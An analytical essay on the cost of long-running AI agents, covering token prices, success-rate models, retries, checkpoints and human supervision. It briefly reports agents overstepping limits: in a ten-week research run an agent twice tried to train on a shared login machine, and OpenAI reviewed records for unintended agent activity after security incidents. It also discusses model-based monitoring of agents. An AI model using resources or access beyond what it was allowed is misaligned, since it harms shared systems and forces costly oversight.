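For a long run, the cached price matters most of the three. GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $480 less than its predecessor, and $420 of that difference comes from cheaper cached text. The two best models in the table have the same prices for new input and output, so almost all of the $145 difference between them comes from the price of re-reading cached text.

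At current flagship prices, the example costs an estimated $350 to $500, about a quarter or less of an estimate from earlier in the year. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, also assumed 6,400 steps for an 80-hour task but used 22 cents a step, which came to $1,900 an attempt with an allowance for growing context. Some of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much the agent reads at each step, so it doesn't measure how far prices fell between February and November.

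Several smaller charges can add to these bills:

- **Storing text in the cache.** OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store GPT-6.2 Astra's input for 30 minutes and $20 to store it for 12 hours, in place of the $8 input price. For the example's new input, that adds about $15 or $90. The longer storage pays for itself only if the cache would otherwise expire more than about 70 times.
- **Very long contexts.** If a request to GPT-6.2 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of input and cached text and raises the output price by half, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The example avoids this because it compacts at 200,000 tokens. Compacting at 400,000 would push the bill up to about $1,070.
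- **Machines.** OpenAI rents agents a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory for 12 cents per 20 minutes, or about $120 for two full weeks. One with 64 gigabytes would cost over $1,900, several times the token bill.
- **Location.** Both companies charge 10% more to process data in a chosen region.

### Why the price per token can mislead

The table assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, but in practice the number varies. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's comparison of the two flagships on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 and cost 5% as much. Fable has the same list prices, except for a lower price for cached text, so the cost difference must come from how many tokens each model used and what share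 of them were cached.

If Astra cost $495 on the two-week task and Fable cost 20 times as much, Fable would cost $9,900, nearly as much as the engineer's $12,000. That is probably too pessimistic. The comparison covers a single benchmark, and Fable's results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model. But the comparison shows that the table's ranking of the two could easily be wrong.

The user's choice of "effort" setting, which controls how much a model reasons, can also change the bill several times over. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), the same request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle cost very different amounts at three effort settings.

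| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.4¢ | 11.6¢ |
| Extra high | 33.9¢ | 17.7¢ |
| Maximum | 63.2¢ | 88.7¢ |

At the two lower settings, the newer model was cheaper by more than its 20% price cut alone would explain. At maximum effort it cost 40% more, so its output must have been about 75% longer. Each result comes from a single drawing, so chance may explain some of the difference, but going from high to maximum effort multiplied the newer model's cost by nearly eight. A buyer who left an agent at maximum effort for two weeks could lose all the savings from a lower price per token.

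On longer work, GPT-6.2 Astra seems to use fewer tokens than its predecessor. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, it scored 9 percentage points higher at less than a third of the cost. With the example's mix of tokens, the new prices alone would cut the bill by about half, so the model must also have used at least a third fewer tokens. If nearly all of the bill was for output, whose price fell by only 20%, the reduction was closer to 60%.

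A cheaper model can sometimes do the work nearly as well. Newsroom America also reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. If the same held for two weeks of connected work, an attempt would cost about $100. It may well not, because a small difference in reliability on short tasks can build up over thousands of steps.

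Cost per task is a better guide than cost per token for choosing between models. Artificial Analysis measures it alongside its Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a chart based on that index, which OpenAI published when it cut Luna's price. Luna scored above 50 at about 5 cents per task, while Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GLM-5.2 Max scored about the same and cost more. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than most frontier models but scored only about 44. At 5 cents each, these tasks must be far shorter than a two-week run, in which a single step by a flagship model would cost that much.

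### How list prices compare with the cost of serving

A list price covers the provider's cost of running the model, plus whatever margin the provider can get. Companies publish little about that margin, but OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price gives a rough idea of it. The day before the cut, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped redesign its serving system and cut serving costs by 20%, as 江 reported. If Luna's costs also fell by 20% and the new price covers them, the old price was at least four times the old cost. Otherwise, Luna's costs fell by much more than 20%, or OpenAI was selling it at a loss at the new price.

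Competition probably explains some of it. Axios reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. OpenAI did not change the flagship's price. The trade site Forkast argues that the leading companies hold their headline prices steady to protect margins and compete through other charges. The matching $8 and $40 prices are consistent with that, but two companies competing closely for the same customers could also reach the same price.

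Faster output costs more because a provider serves many users at once on the same chips, and speeding up one user's output means sharing those chips among fewer people. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI charges double for its fast mode, and its Ultrafast mode costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. In the running example with GPT-6.2 Astra, the bill would rise from $495 to about $990 in fast mode, $1,480 in Ultrafast, and $2,970 in Ultrafast from March 2027. All of these are below the break-even price of $3,600 per attempt.

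Discounts for accepting slower responses are harder for a long-running agent to use, because each step of its run depends on the one before. OpenAI charges half price for batch work, and takes 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. If every step were a separate request and took the full two hours, a run of 6,400 steps would take almost a year and a half. The discounts suit parts of a project that an agent can hand off all at once, such as reviewing several hundred files.

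Many people pay for agents through a flat monthly subscription, which can make a long run look cheaper than it is. Suppose a $200 plan allows $1,000 worth of tokens at list prices. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance gets an 80% discount, but one who uses less than $200 worth pays more than list price. Two attempts at the example would use up the month's allowance. Providers limit how much subscribers can use, and OpenAI's help pages now describe per-token billing for some ChatGPT use. An employer who wants to run many agents for weeks should budget at list price, because the subscription discount may not be available for that many runs.

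### What could slow the decline

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in cost into three factors. For the science questions, the overall decline is 5.3-fold a year, with a factor of about 1.4 from cheaper hardware and about 3.2 from better algorithms. The remaining factor, about 1.15, is how much faster the cost fell for all models than for open-weight models alone. Anyone can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the extra decline among other models to competition. For mathematics, the competition factor is much larger, about 2.5.

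A shortage of memory chips or other computing hardware would affect the smallest technical part of the price decline. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, the cost of reaching a given score on the science questions would still fall about 3.7-fold a year. If hardware prices doubled over a year, that cost would still fall 1.9-fold. After a year, the example's $495 would become about $93 at the full measured rate, $133 with flat hardware prices and $266 with doubled ones.

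The estimate for algorithms is less secure than it seems from these figures, because it comes from open-weight models that improved on all earlier ones in score or price. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a fixed score on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes a rise. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers had other aims, such as speed. The faster rate is more relevant to buyers, who can choose the best offer, but it depends on developers continuing to improve on the best available scores or prices.

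Demand could also keep prices up while costs fall. In a post the day after the Luna cut, OpenAI argued that cheaper intelligence makes more work worth doing, which brings in revenue to invest in better models. If the extra work grows faster than the supply of chips, providers will have less reason to pass on savings. This would probably affect flagship models most. In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value over most of the low and middle price range, but proprietary models had most of the highest scores, so buyers of the most capable models had fewer alternatives.

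For the two-week task, a slower decline in prices would mainly delay savings. At current flagship prices, an attempt already costs between a tenth and a seventh of the $3,600 break-even price, if the model uses about as many tokens as the example assumes and one attempt in three succeeds.

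## Allowing for failed attempts and retries

The $500 bill for the 80-hour software task covers one attempt, whether or not it works. The cost per success is that bill divided by the chance of success, *R*, so an agent that succeeds one time in four costs $2,000 per success. If *R* is zero, the cost is infinite, so *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) includes hiring a human expert as an option and uses the cheapest option's cost. It assumes the expert is almost always right.

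Spending more on each attempt saves money only if it raises *R* by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of the attempt. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer. On their benchmark questions, the gains rarely justified the cost.

### The half-life model

To price long tasks, a buyer needs to know how quickly *R* falls as they get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

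*R = 2^(−T/h)*

Here *T* is the task length and *h* is the half-life, which in this model equals METR's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of five hours succeeds on 50% of five-hour tasks, 25% of ten-hour tasks and 6% of 20-hour tasks. Ord attributes this decline to long tasks being chains of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and to agents not being very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

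If tokens cost *c* per hour of human work, an attempt costs *c × T*, and

*cost per success = c × T × 2^(T/h)*

The human cost is the wage times *T*. The exponential term eventually makes the agent more expensive than the person, however cheap it is at first.

Stakenborg's *Agent Economics* put numbers into this formula in February 2026. It assumed a half-life of five hours, a cost of 22 cents a step, and small allowances for growing context and human oversight. It used the same steps per hour and wage as the running example.

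| Task length | Chance of success | Expected attempts | Agent cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 33% | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 10.9% | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | 65,536 | $124 million | $12,000 |

Stakenborg concluded that cheaper tokens could not fix this and that only a longer half-life would. The algebra supports that. Setting the agent's cost per success equal to the human's gives

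*break-even task length = h × log₂(wage / c)*

At 22 cents a step, *c* is $17.60, and the break-even length is about 3.1 half-lives, or 15 hours. Halving the price of tokens adds one half-life, or five hours, to the break-even length, while doubling the half-life doubles it. For an 80-hour task to break even, either tokens would have to become about 7,700 times cheaper or the half-life would have to rise from five hours to 26.

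The lower token bill from the earlier sections therefore makes little difference by itself. At $500 for 80 hours, *c* is $6.25 and the break-even length rises from 15 hours to 23, but the 80-hour task would still cost $33 million.

### Updating the half-life

The half-life has changed much more than the token bill. Faisal reports a one-week horizon, which is a half-life of 40 hours. At that half-life, the 80-hour task needs four attempts instead of 65,536 and costs $2,000 at the current token bill. Even at Stakenborg's $1,900 per attempt, it would cost $7,600, which is less than the engineer costs.

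Because the one-week figure is so uncertain, the table below also gives half-lives of 20 and 80 hours. It uses the $6.25 rate throughout.

| Task length | Human cost | h = 20 hours | h = 40 hours | h = 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $350 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 160 hours | $24,000 | $256,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| 320 hours | $48,000 | $131 million | $512,000 | $32,000 |

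With a 40-hour half-life, the agent breaks even at 183 hours, or about four and a half working weeks. The conclusion of *Agent Economics* still holds, but the task length at which it applies has risen from about two days to more than a month. A later version of the estimate assumed that horizons would double every seven months and reach 40 hours in November 2027. If Faisal's figure is right, they reached 40 hours a year earlier than that. At the pace Faisal gives, a doubling every 3.6 months, the break-even length would grow tenfold in a year.

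### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Multiplying a small chance of failure over many hours gives the half-life model its enormous numbers, and small changes in the shape of the curve can remove most of them. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or bed in. It can be written as

*R = 2^(−(T/H)^κ)*

where *H* is the 50% horizon. When κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hours becomes less likely to fail in the next one. When κ is above 1, the failure rate rises.

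Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Stakenborg then used a κ of 0.7 to revise the cost of the 80-hour task with a five-hour horizon from tens of millions of dollars to $176,000, or about 15 times the human price. The break-even length rose from roughly 16 hours to 24.

METR's own curve, the log-logistic, gives a still smaller number. Under this curve, the expected number of attempts is 1 + (*T*/*H*)^β, which grows as a power of task length rather than exponentially.

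| Curve | Attempts at 80 hours, 5-hour horizon | Attempts at 80 hours, 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 65,536 | 4.0 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 125 | 3.1 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 17 | 3.0 |

In the middle column, where the task is 16 times as long as the horizon, the answer depends almost entirely on which curve is used. The three curves give nearly the same answer in the right-hand column, where the task is twice as long as the horizon. The $124 million figure came from extending one curve into a range where METR had almost no data.

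A constant failure rate implies that an agent's 50% horizon is about three times as long as its 80% horizon. Measured ratios are higher. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, and METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports ratios of four to six across models. On a Weibull curve, those ratios correspond to a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and does not rule out 50% longer. That would bring some models back to the ratio that a constant rate predicts.

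Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit about equally well, each doing better for seven models. But κ was below 1 for every model, and this was enough for Ord to accept, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the constant rate was probably wrong and that agents do better on tasks beyond their horizon than the half-life model implies.

That conclusion may have been premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this kind can't reveal how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. The agent soon fails on the tasks with high rates, so its successes on long tasks come mostly from those with low rates, and the average curve flattens as if the failure rate were falling. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote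 to the original half-life paper. Zhao shows that the same curve is also compatible with rising failure rates.

Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. If each task had a constant failure rate, four successes in four runs would be as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four straight successes would be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites measurements by Merlet Echavarría in which that horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, a factor below four means the chance of failure on a given task rises more than proportionally with its length.

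In Zhao's analysis of METR's runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. In METR's older data, all five frontier models showed evidence of a rising one. In the newer data, nine of ten did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The result also depends on untested assumptions, including that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty. The more useful finding for a buyer is that an agent's attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, which undermines the formula for retries.

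### When the next attempt fails for the same reason

Zhao quotes Fithian's finding that METR's repeated runs of one model on one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened only about 60% of the time.

Suppose an agent always solves a third of 80-hour tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest. METR found this three-way split for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon. The agent's average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives an expected cost of two attempts, or $1,000, per success. But on a third of the tasks, a buyer who keeps retrying until the agent succeeds will never stop. A sensible buyer gives up at some point and pays the engineer $12,000 to do the task.

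| Attempts allowed | Chance the agent succeeds | Average token cost | Average total, with engineer as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $500 | $6,500 |
| 2 | 58% | $750 | $5,750 |
| 3 | 63% | $960 | $5,460 |
| 4 | 65% | $1,150 | $5,400 |
| 5 | 66% | $1,320 | $5,450 |

Here, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent. Later attempts add even less. The cheapest policy allows four attempts, but nearly all the saving comes from the first two.

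In general, another attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the human price. In the example, that threshold is $500/$12,000, or about 4%. The chance of success is 5.6% for the fourth attempt after three failures and 2.9% for the fifth after four, so a buyer can set a spending cap of about four attempts' worth of tokens before the run starts. The hard part is guessing the share of hopeless tasks, which will be larger than a third for tasks well beyond the agent's horizon.

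Giving up earlier within an attempt saves money too. If a buyer could stop a run at the moment it went wrong, the constant-rate model gives

*cost per success = c × (h / ln 2) × (2^(T/h) − 1)*

Stopping each failed attempt as soon as it goes wrong cuts the cost of the 80-hour task from $2,000 to about $1,080 with a 40-hour half-life. With a five-hour half-life, the cost falls from $33 million to $3 million, so early stopping still leaves the cost very high when the half-life is much shorter than the task. Real savings will be smaller, since nobody will notice every mistake immediately and the models in Bai and colleagues' experiments did not help recognize hopeless tasks.

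### Saving work at checkpoints

The discussion so far has assumed that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. But an agent can resume from a checkpoint, just as an engineer who breaks something on the ninth day of a project doesn't start again from the first. At a checkpoint, the harness tests the work so far and saves it. If the next piece of work fails its test, the agent tries again from the last saved version.

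Suppose there is a checkpoint after every *s* hours of human work. The project then has *T*/*s* segments. Each attempt at a segment costs *c × s* and succeeds with probability 2^(−s/h), so each segment takes 2^(s/h) attempts on average. Multiplying these together gives

*expected cost = (T/s) × (c × s) × 2^(s/h) = T × c × 2^(s/h)*

The task length *T* is no longer in the exponent, so a task twice as long costs twice as much, as it does for a person. The ratio of AI cost to human cost therefore stops rising with task length.

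With a checkpoint every two hours and the original five-hour half-life, each two-hour segment takes an average of 2^(2/5), or 1.32, attempts. Failures therefore add 32% to the token bill, raising the example's $500 to about $660. Without checkpoints, the same agent and task came to $124 million. At the 22 cents a step in *Agent Economics*, including its allowance for growing context, the bill with checkpoints would be about $2,500, a fifth of the engineer's price.

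The choice of curve hardly affects this result. With the same spacing and horizon, failures add 44% on the Weibull curve (κ = 0.7) and 40% on the log-logistic curve (β = 1). Checkpoints keep each attempt short, and METR has plenty of data at those lengths, where the curves agree.

Stakenborg saw less benefit in dividing tasks. In the first version of the estimate, splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight parts lowers its cost from 4.3 times the human price to between one and two times. That range seems too high given the estimate's other figures. Its table lists a four-hour task at $195, so six would cost $1,170. Five handoffs at $15 each bring the total to $1,245, about a third of the human's $3,600.

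The revised version argues that splitting a plan among agents is worse than having one agent retry the whole plan, because each new agent begins at the high failure rate found at the start of a task. This is correct if every part gets only one attempt, but not if the buyer can repeat a failed part without repeating the others. The same post estimates elsewhere that eight ten-hour pieces would cost less than half as much as one 80-hour run.

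### How often to check

Checking costs money as well, so the best spacing is not simply the shortest. If each check costs *v*, the expected cost becomes

*T × (c + v/s) × 2^(s/h)*

Frequent checks raise the *v/s* term, and rare ones raise the exponential term. The cost is lowest when

*s = (−v + √(v² + 4cvh / ln 2)) / (2c)*

For cheap checks, the best spacing is close to √(*vh* / (*c* ln 2)), so quadrupling the price of a check only doubles the spacing. For very expensive checks, it approaches 1.44 half-lives. The table applies the formula to the 80-hour task.

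| Cost per check | Best spacing, h = 5 hours | Total cost | Best spacing, h = 40 hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.0 hour | $670 | 3.0 hours | $555 |
| $10 | 2.7 hours | $1,160 | 8.8 hours | $690 |
| $75 | 5.1 hours | $3,400 | 21 hours | $1,130 |

An automatic test suite might cost a dollar, while half an hour of an engineer's time costs $75. When the engineer checks the weaker agent's work, checking accounts for about 70% of the $3,400 total. The total can therefore depend more on how the work is checked, and how much checking a long run needs, than on the price of tokens.

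Even very unreliable agents can be cheap to run if checking their work is cheap. The 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal work implies a half-life of 50 minutes if the failure rate is constant. With a $1 check every 15 minutes, an 80-hour task would cost about $1,010. But nobody has a reliable $1 check for this kind of messy internal work.

### Errors that pass the checks

The checkpoint formula assumes that every failure is caught at the next checkpoint. Suppose instead that the tests catch 90% of failed segments. With two-hour segments and a five-hour half-life, 24% of attempts fail, and about 3% of the segments that pass contain an undetected error. The project has 40 segments, so the chance that all are correct is 28%.

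If a final test finds the problem and the agent has to start the whole project again, the expected cost is about $2,250. That is affordable, but the expected cost again grows exponentially with the length of the project. Imperfect checks lengthen the half-life, in this case from five hours to 44, and the agent becomes more expensive than the engineer at about 190 hours. Catching 99% of failures would lengthen the half-life to about 430 hours. For an agent that starts with a 40-hour half-life, catching 90% puts the break-even length at about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year.

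Bad design decisions are the errors most likely to slip through. An agent might choose a data format on the first day that cannot support a requirement nobody tests until the second week. Every segment passes its own test, but much of the saved work turns out to be useless. The calculation above treats each such discovery as a complete restart. That is pessimistic for software, where someone can often repair the fault and keep most of the code, but it would be about right for a research project in which the agent had spent two weeks testing the wrong hypothesis.

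The formula also applies only to work that divides into parts, each with a result worth testing. Debugging one fault in a large system may produce nothing to save until the agent finds the cause. If the longest indivisible piece is 20 hours, then *s* can't be less than 20 for that piece, even if the formula gives a smaller value. With a five-hour half-life, that piece alone would take 16 attempts on average and cost $2,000 in tokens. With a 40-hour half-life, it would take 1.4 attempts and cost $177, so stronger models reduce the need for checkpoints most in work where checkpoints are hardest to set.

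### Segments the agent cannot do

Checkpoints do not make repeated attempts at a segment independent. If 5% of two-hour segments are impossible for the agent, a 40-segment project has a 13% chance of containing none of them, so an agent working without human help would usually fail to finish.

But an engineer can do the segments that the agent fails to complete. If the agent gives up on a segment after four failed attempts at $12.50 each, and the engineer then takes two hours to do it, that segment costs $350. With the five-hour half-life for the other segments, the whole project would cost about $1,330 if 5% of segments were impossible for the agent and $3,330 if 20% were. An engineer who hadn't followed the project would need more than two hours per segment, but even at four hours, the project would cost only about $5,700 in the 20% case.

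Failed attempts can also produce usable work, which the formula for cost per success ignores. If a failed attempt at an 80-hour task leaves 70% of the work usable, an engineer could finish it in 24 hours for $3,600. For an agent that succeeds one time in four, a single attempt followed by human repair when needed would cost $3,200 on average. Independent retries would be cheaper, at $2,000, but repair still works when the next attempt would fail for the same reason. However, the engineer must be able to tell which work is sound, because the failed attempt saves nothing if finding the bad 30% takes as long as writing the program.

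## Adding the cost of human supervision and checking

An agent working on the 80-hour software project also takes up some of an engineer's time. The engineer has to explain what to build, catch and fix problems, and decide whether to accept the result. With a checkpoint every two hours, the tokens cost about $660, the same as about 4.4 hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour.

### Four kinds of human work

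Specifying the task means writing down what the agent should build, what it must not change and how to recognize success. A human engineer needs a brief too, so only the extra detail counts as a cost of using an agent. Specification time probably grows more slowly than the length of the task, because a few pages of requirements can cover a month of work as well as a week. Specification is also the work that people have handed over to agents least. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens that agents wrote for the company's researchers between January and August 2026.

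Longer runs take more time to monitor, but other models can do much of the monitoring. In the running example, the agent reads and writes 9.6 million new tokens. A second copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could read all of them once and write a 100-token verdict on each step for about $100, while ten hours of an engineer's time would cost $1,500. A monitor that sees one step at a time would miss mistakes that only show up across many steps, so it can't replace the engineer completely. Agents are already fairly good at some kinds of monitoring. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs in which researchers asked them to monitor a training run, compared with 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

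Stepping in means correcting an agent that is stuck or has misunderstood something. If agents get stuck at a steady rate, this work grows in proportion to task length. Other agents can also do some of it. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

The time needed to review the result grows at least in proportion to the amount of output. Tests can replace the part of a review that checks whether the program works, but they are much less useful for judging whether the design will meet future requirements or whether the agent built the right thing.

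A company that runs many agents may also have to investigate their behavior long after the runs finish. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing a Guardian article, reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. That is about the same as the inference spending of 830 of its median researchers. The review followed a series of security incidents, so its cost is a poor guide to routine costs, but no estimate for a single run would include it.

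### Interventions and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI has published some of the best data on how often people intervene in agents' work. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long each would probably have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

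OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November. EconoTimes reports the share of tasks that agents finished without human help in March and October. The last two rows below use these shares to estimate how many interventions an 80-hour task would need.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks finished without help | 23% | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks finished without help | 13% | 35% |
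| Interventions in 80 hours, judging by the shorter tasks | 39 | 21 |
| Interventions in 80 hours, judging by the longer tasks | 27 | 14 |

The estimate assumes that the need for help arises at a constant rate per hour of human work, so that

*average interventions per task = −ln(share finished without help)*

For the shorter tasks in October, that gives 0.78 interventions in about three hours of work, or 21 in 80 hours. If each intervention took half an hour, an engineer would spend roughly 7 to 10 hours on them over the whole project. The number of interventions fell by almost half in seven months, so this cost is falling quickly.

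The true number could be higher or lower. Tasks that the agent failed also count as not finished without help, even though help might not have saved them. But an agent that needs help once may be more likely to need it again. The percentages also cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers presumably kept some of the harder work for themselves.

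OpenAI also measured its agents' total runtime, which by mid-August had reached 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organization. Before June, total agent runtime had been below total human working time. The figure adds up the hours of agents working at the same time, including those that other agents started. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio amounts to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and does not mean that one AI did three days' research in a day.

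This ratio limits how much supervision the agents could have received. Even if researchers had done nothing but supervise for eight hours a day, each agent-hour would have received an average of 19 minutes of human attention, worth about $48 at $150 an hour. A two-week task might keep an agent running for 24 to 48 hours, which would require 8 to 15 hours of supervision at that rate. Since researchers also had other work, the actual average was presumably well below 19 minutes.

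In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, which are what outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users were spending as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that median use in research, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

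These figures suggest that people are not always the larger cost. A researcher who spends eight hours supervising at $150 an hour costs $1,200, twice the median inference bill but about a sixth of the bill at the 90th percentile. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average was at least $940 a day, or about $38 per agent-hour. At that rate, a run of 24 to 48 hours would cost roughly $900 to $1,800 in tokens, more than the $660 in the example. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers may use more expensive settings than an ordinary software project needs, and the spending and runtime figures may be averages over different days.

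The measurements leave out much that a buyer would want to know. The count of tasks with interventions does not show how long each intervention took, and none of the figures separates out the time people spent reviewing finished work. The classifier's success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the ones that need the most checking. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The longest tasks in the published comparison are eight hours long, a tenth as long as the running example.

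### A research run that lasted ten weeks

In a much longer run, described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a language-model agent worked mostly alone to improve an unusual design for an image-recognition network. The agent proposed a change, edited the code or settings, submitted a training job and stopped until the job finished. It kept the change only if the result improved. Over about ten weeks it tested roughly 100 ideas, using 2,400 hours of GPU time. Training and queuing for the computers took up about 90% of the elapsed time.

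Safdar and Saadeldin did not log token use, but they estimate it at tens of millions. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, 50 million tokens would cost $400 if all of them were new input. Their estimate probably leaves out most of the text that the agent re-read. Divided among the 130 or so substantial training jobs, 50 million tokens is under 400,000 per job, enough for fewer than four steps at the running example's average context. If the agent took 30 steps per job with a context that long, re-reading would add about $170, keeping the token bill under $600.

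Human supervision cost far more than the tokens. Someone spent one to two hours a day during active phases watching for failures and getting the agent going again. If all 50 working days were active, that comes to 50 to 100 hours, or $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour. Even one hour on half of those days would cost $3,750, more than six times the token bill. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the training jobs would cost another $4,800, though a human researcher running the same experiments would have to pay for them too.

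The agent may not have saved money. A full-time researcher would cost $60,000 for ten weeks, but could have done other work during the much of that time spent waiting for results. Fifty to 100 hours of oversight comes to 30 to 60 minutes per experiment. In the first phase, 40 of the 42 experiments only changed settings, which a specialist could perhaps have done in less time. Safdar and Saadeldin did not compare the agent with a human doing the same project, and they do not claim that it was cheaper.

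The most valuable human work may have taken very little time. The full record lists nine interventions, including the original brief and the decision to stop. In the last 29 experiments of the first phase, only six changes helped, and they improved accuracy by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent kept proposing similar changes without recognizing that the approach was exhausted. People then gave it access to research papers and told it that it could change the code. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. Safdar and Saadeldin think the run would almost certainly have got no further without this intervention. A buyer who cut supervision to save a few hundred dollars could therefore waste weeks of computing.

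Other interventions were needed only once. Early on, the agent twice tried to train a model on a shared login computer, so the researchers added a script that blocked this. It also misread the status of queued jobs, so they gave it a simpler tool for checking. Because software now prevents these mistakes, a second project with the same setup should need less supervision.

### How cost models treat review and rework

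El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a way to estimate the cost of software projects that use agents. It adds the token bill, the cost of human oversight and the cost of other infrastructure. The human part for each piece of work is

*human cost = (reviews × hours per review × wage) + (rejection rate × hours of rework × wage)*

In El-Ramly's model, each rejected piece of work adds the cost of tokens for another attempt and of the time a person spends finding and directing the repair. El-Ramly gives two hypothetical examples. For a simple form field, tokens cost $0.38 and human oversight costs $6.51. For a complex feature with only one planned review, tokens cost $35.48 and oversight costs $117.50. Tokens are a larger share of the total in the second example, but oversight still accounts for most of it, partly because reviewers reject 45% of the work and each rejection takes three hours to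 resolve.

The model has not been tested on real projects, and its estimate of human cost excludes planning and writing specifications. Its most useful feature for long runs is a scale of four oversight levels, from a review at each milestone to approval of every action. The table applies these levels to the running example, using assumed review counts and times.

| What a person reviews | Reviews | Time for each | Total hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
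|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each milestone | 2 | 2 hours | 4 | $600 |
| Each feature | 10 | 30 minutes | 5 | $750 |
| Each two-hour segment | 40 | 15 minutes | 10 | $1,500 |
| Every action | 6,400 | 30 seconds | 53 | $8,000 |

If approving an action took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the cost in the last row would rise to $16,000, more than hiring the engineer to do the whole project. El-Ramly recommends this level of supervision for safety-critical systems and wherever regulations require it. For such work, cheaper tokens would barely affect whether an agent was worth using.

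Some evidence suggests that the cost of work with AI depends heavily on checking. El-Ramly cites an experiment by Alaswad and colleagues in which 22 developers completed 110 real tasks with older language models. Human validation and correction affected the total effort more than the size of the task or the amount of code did.

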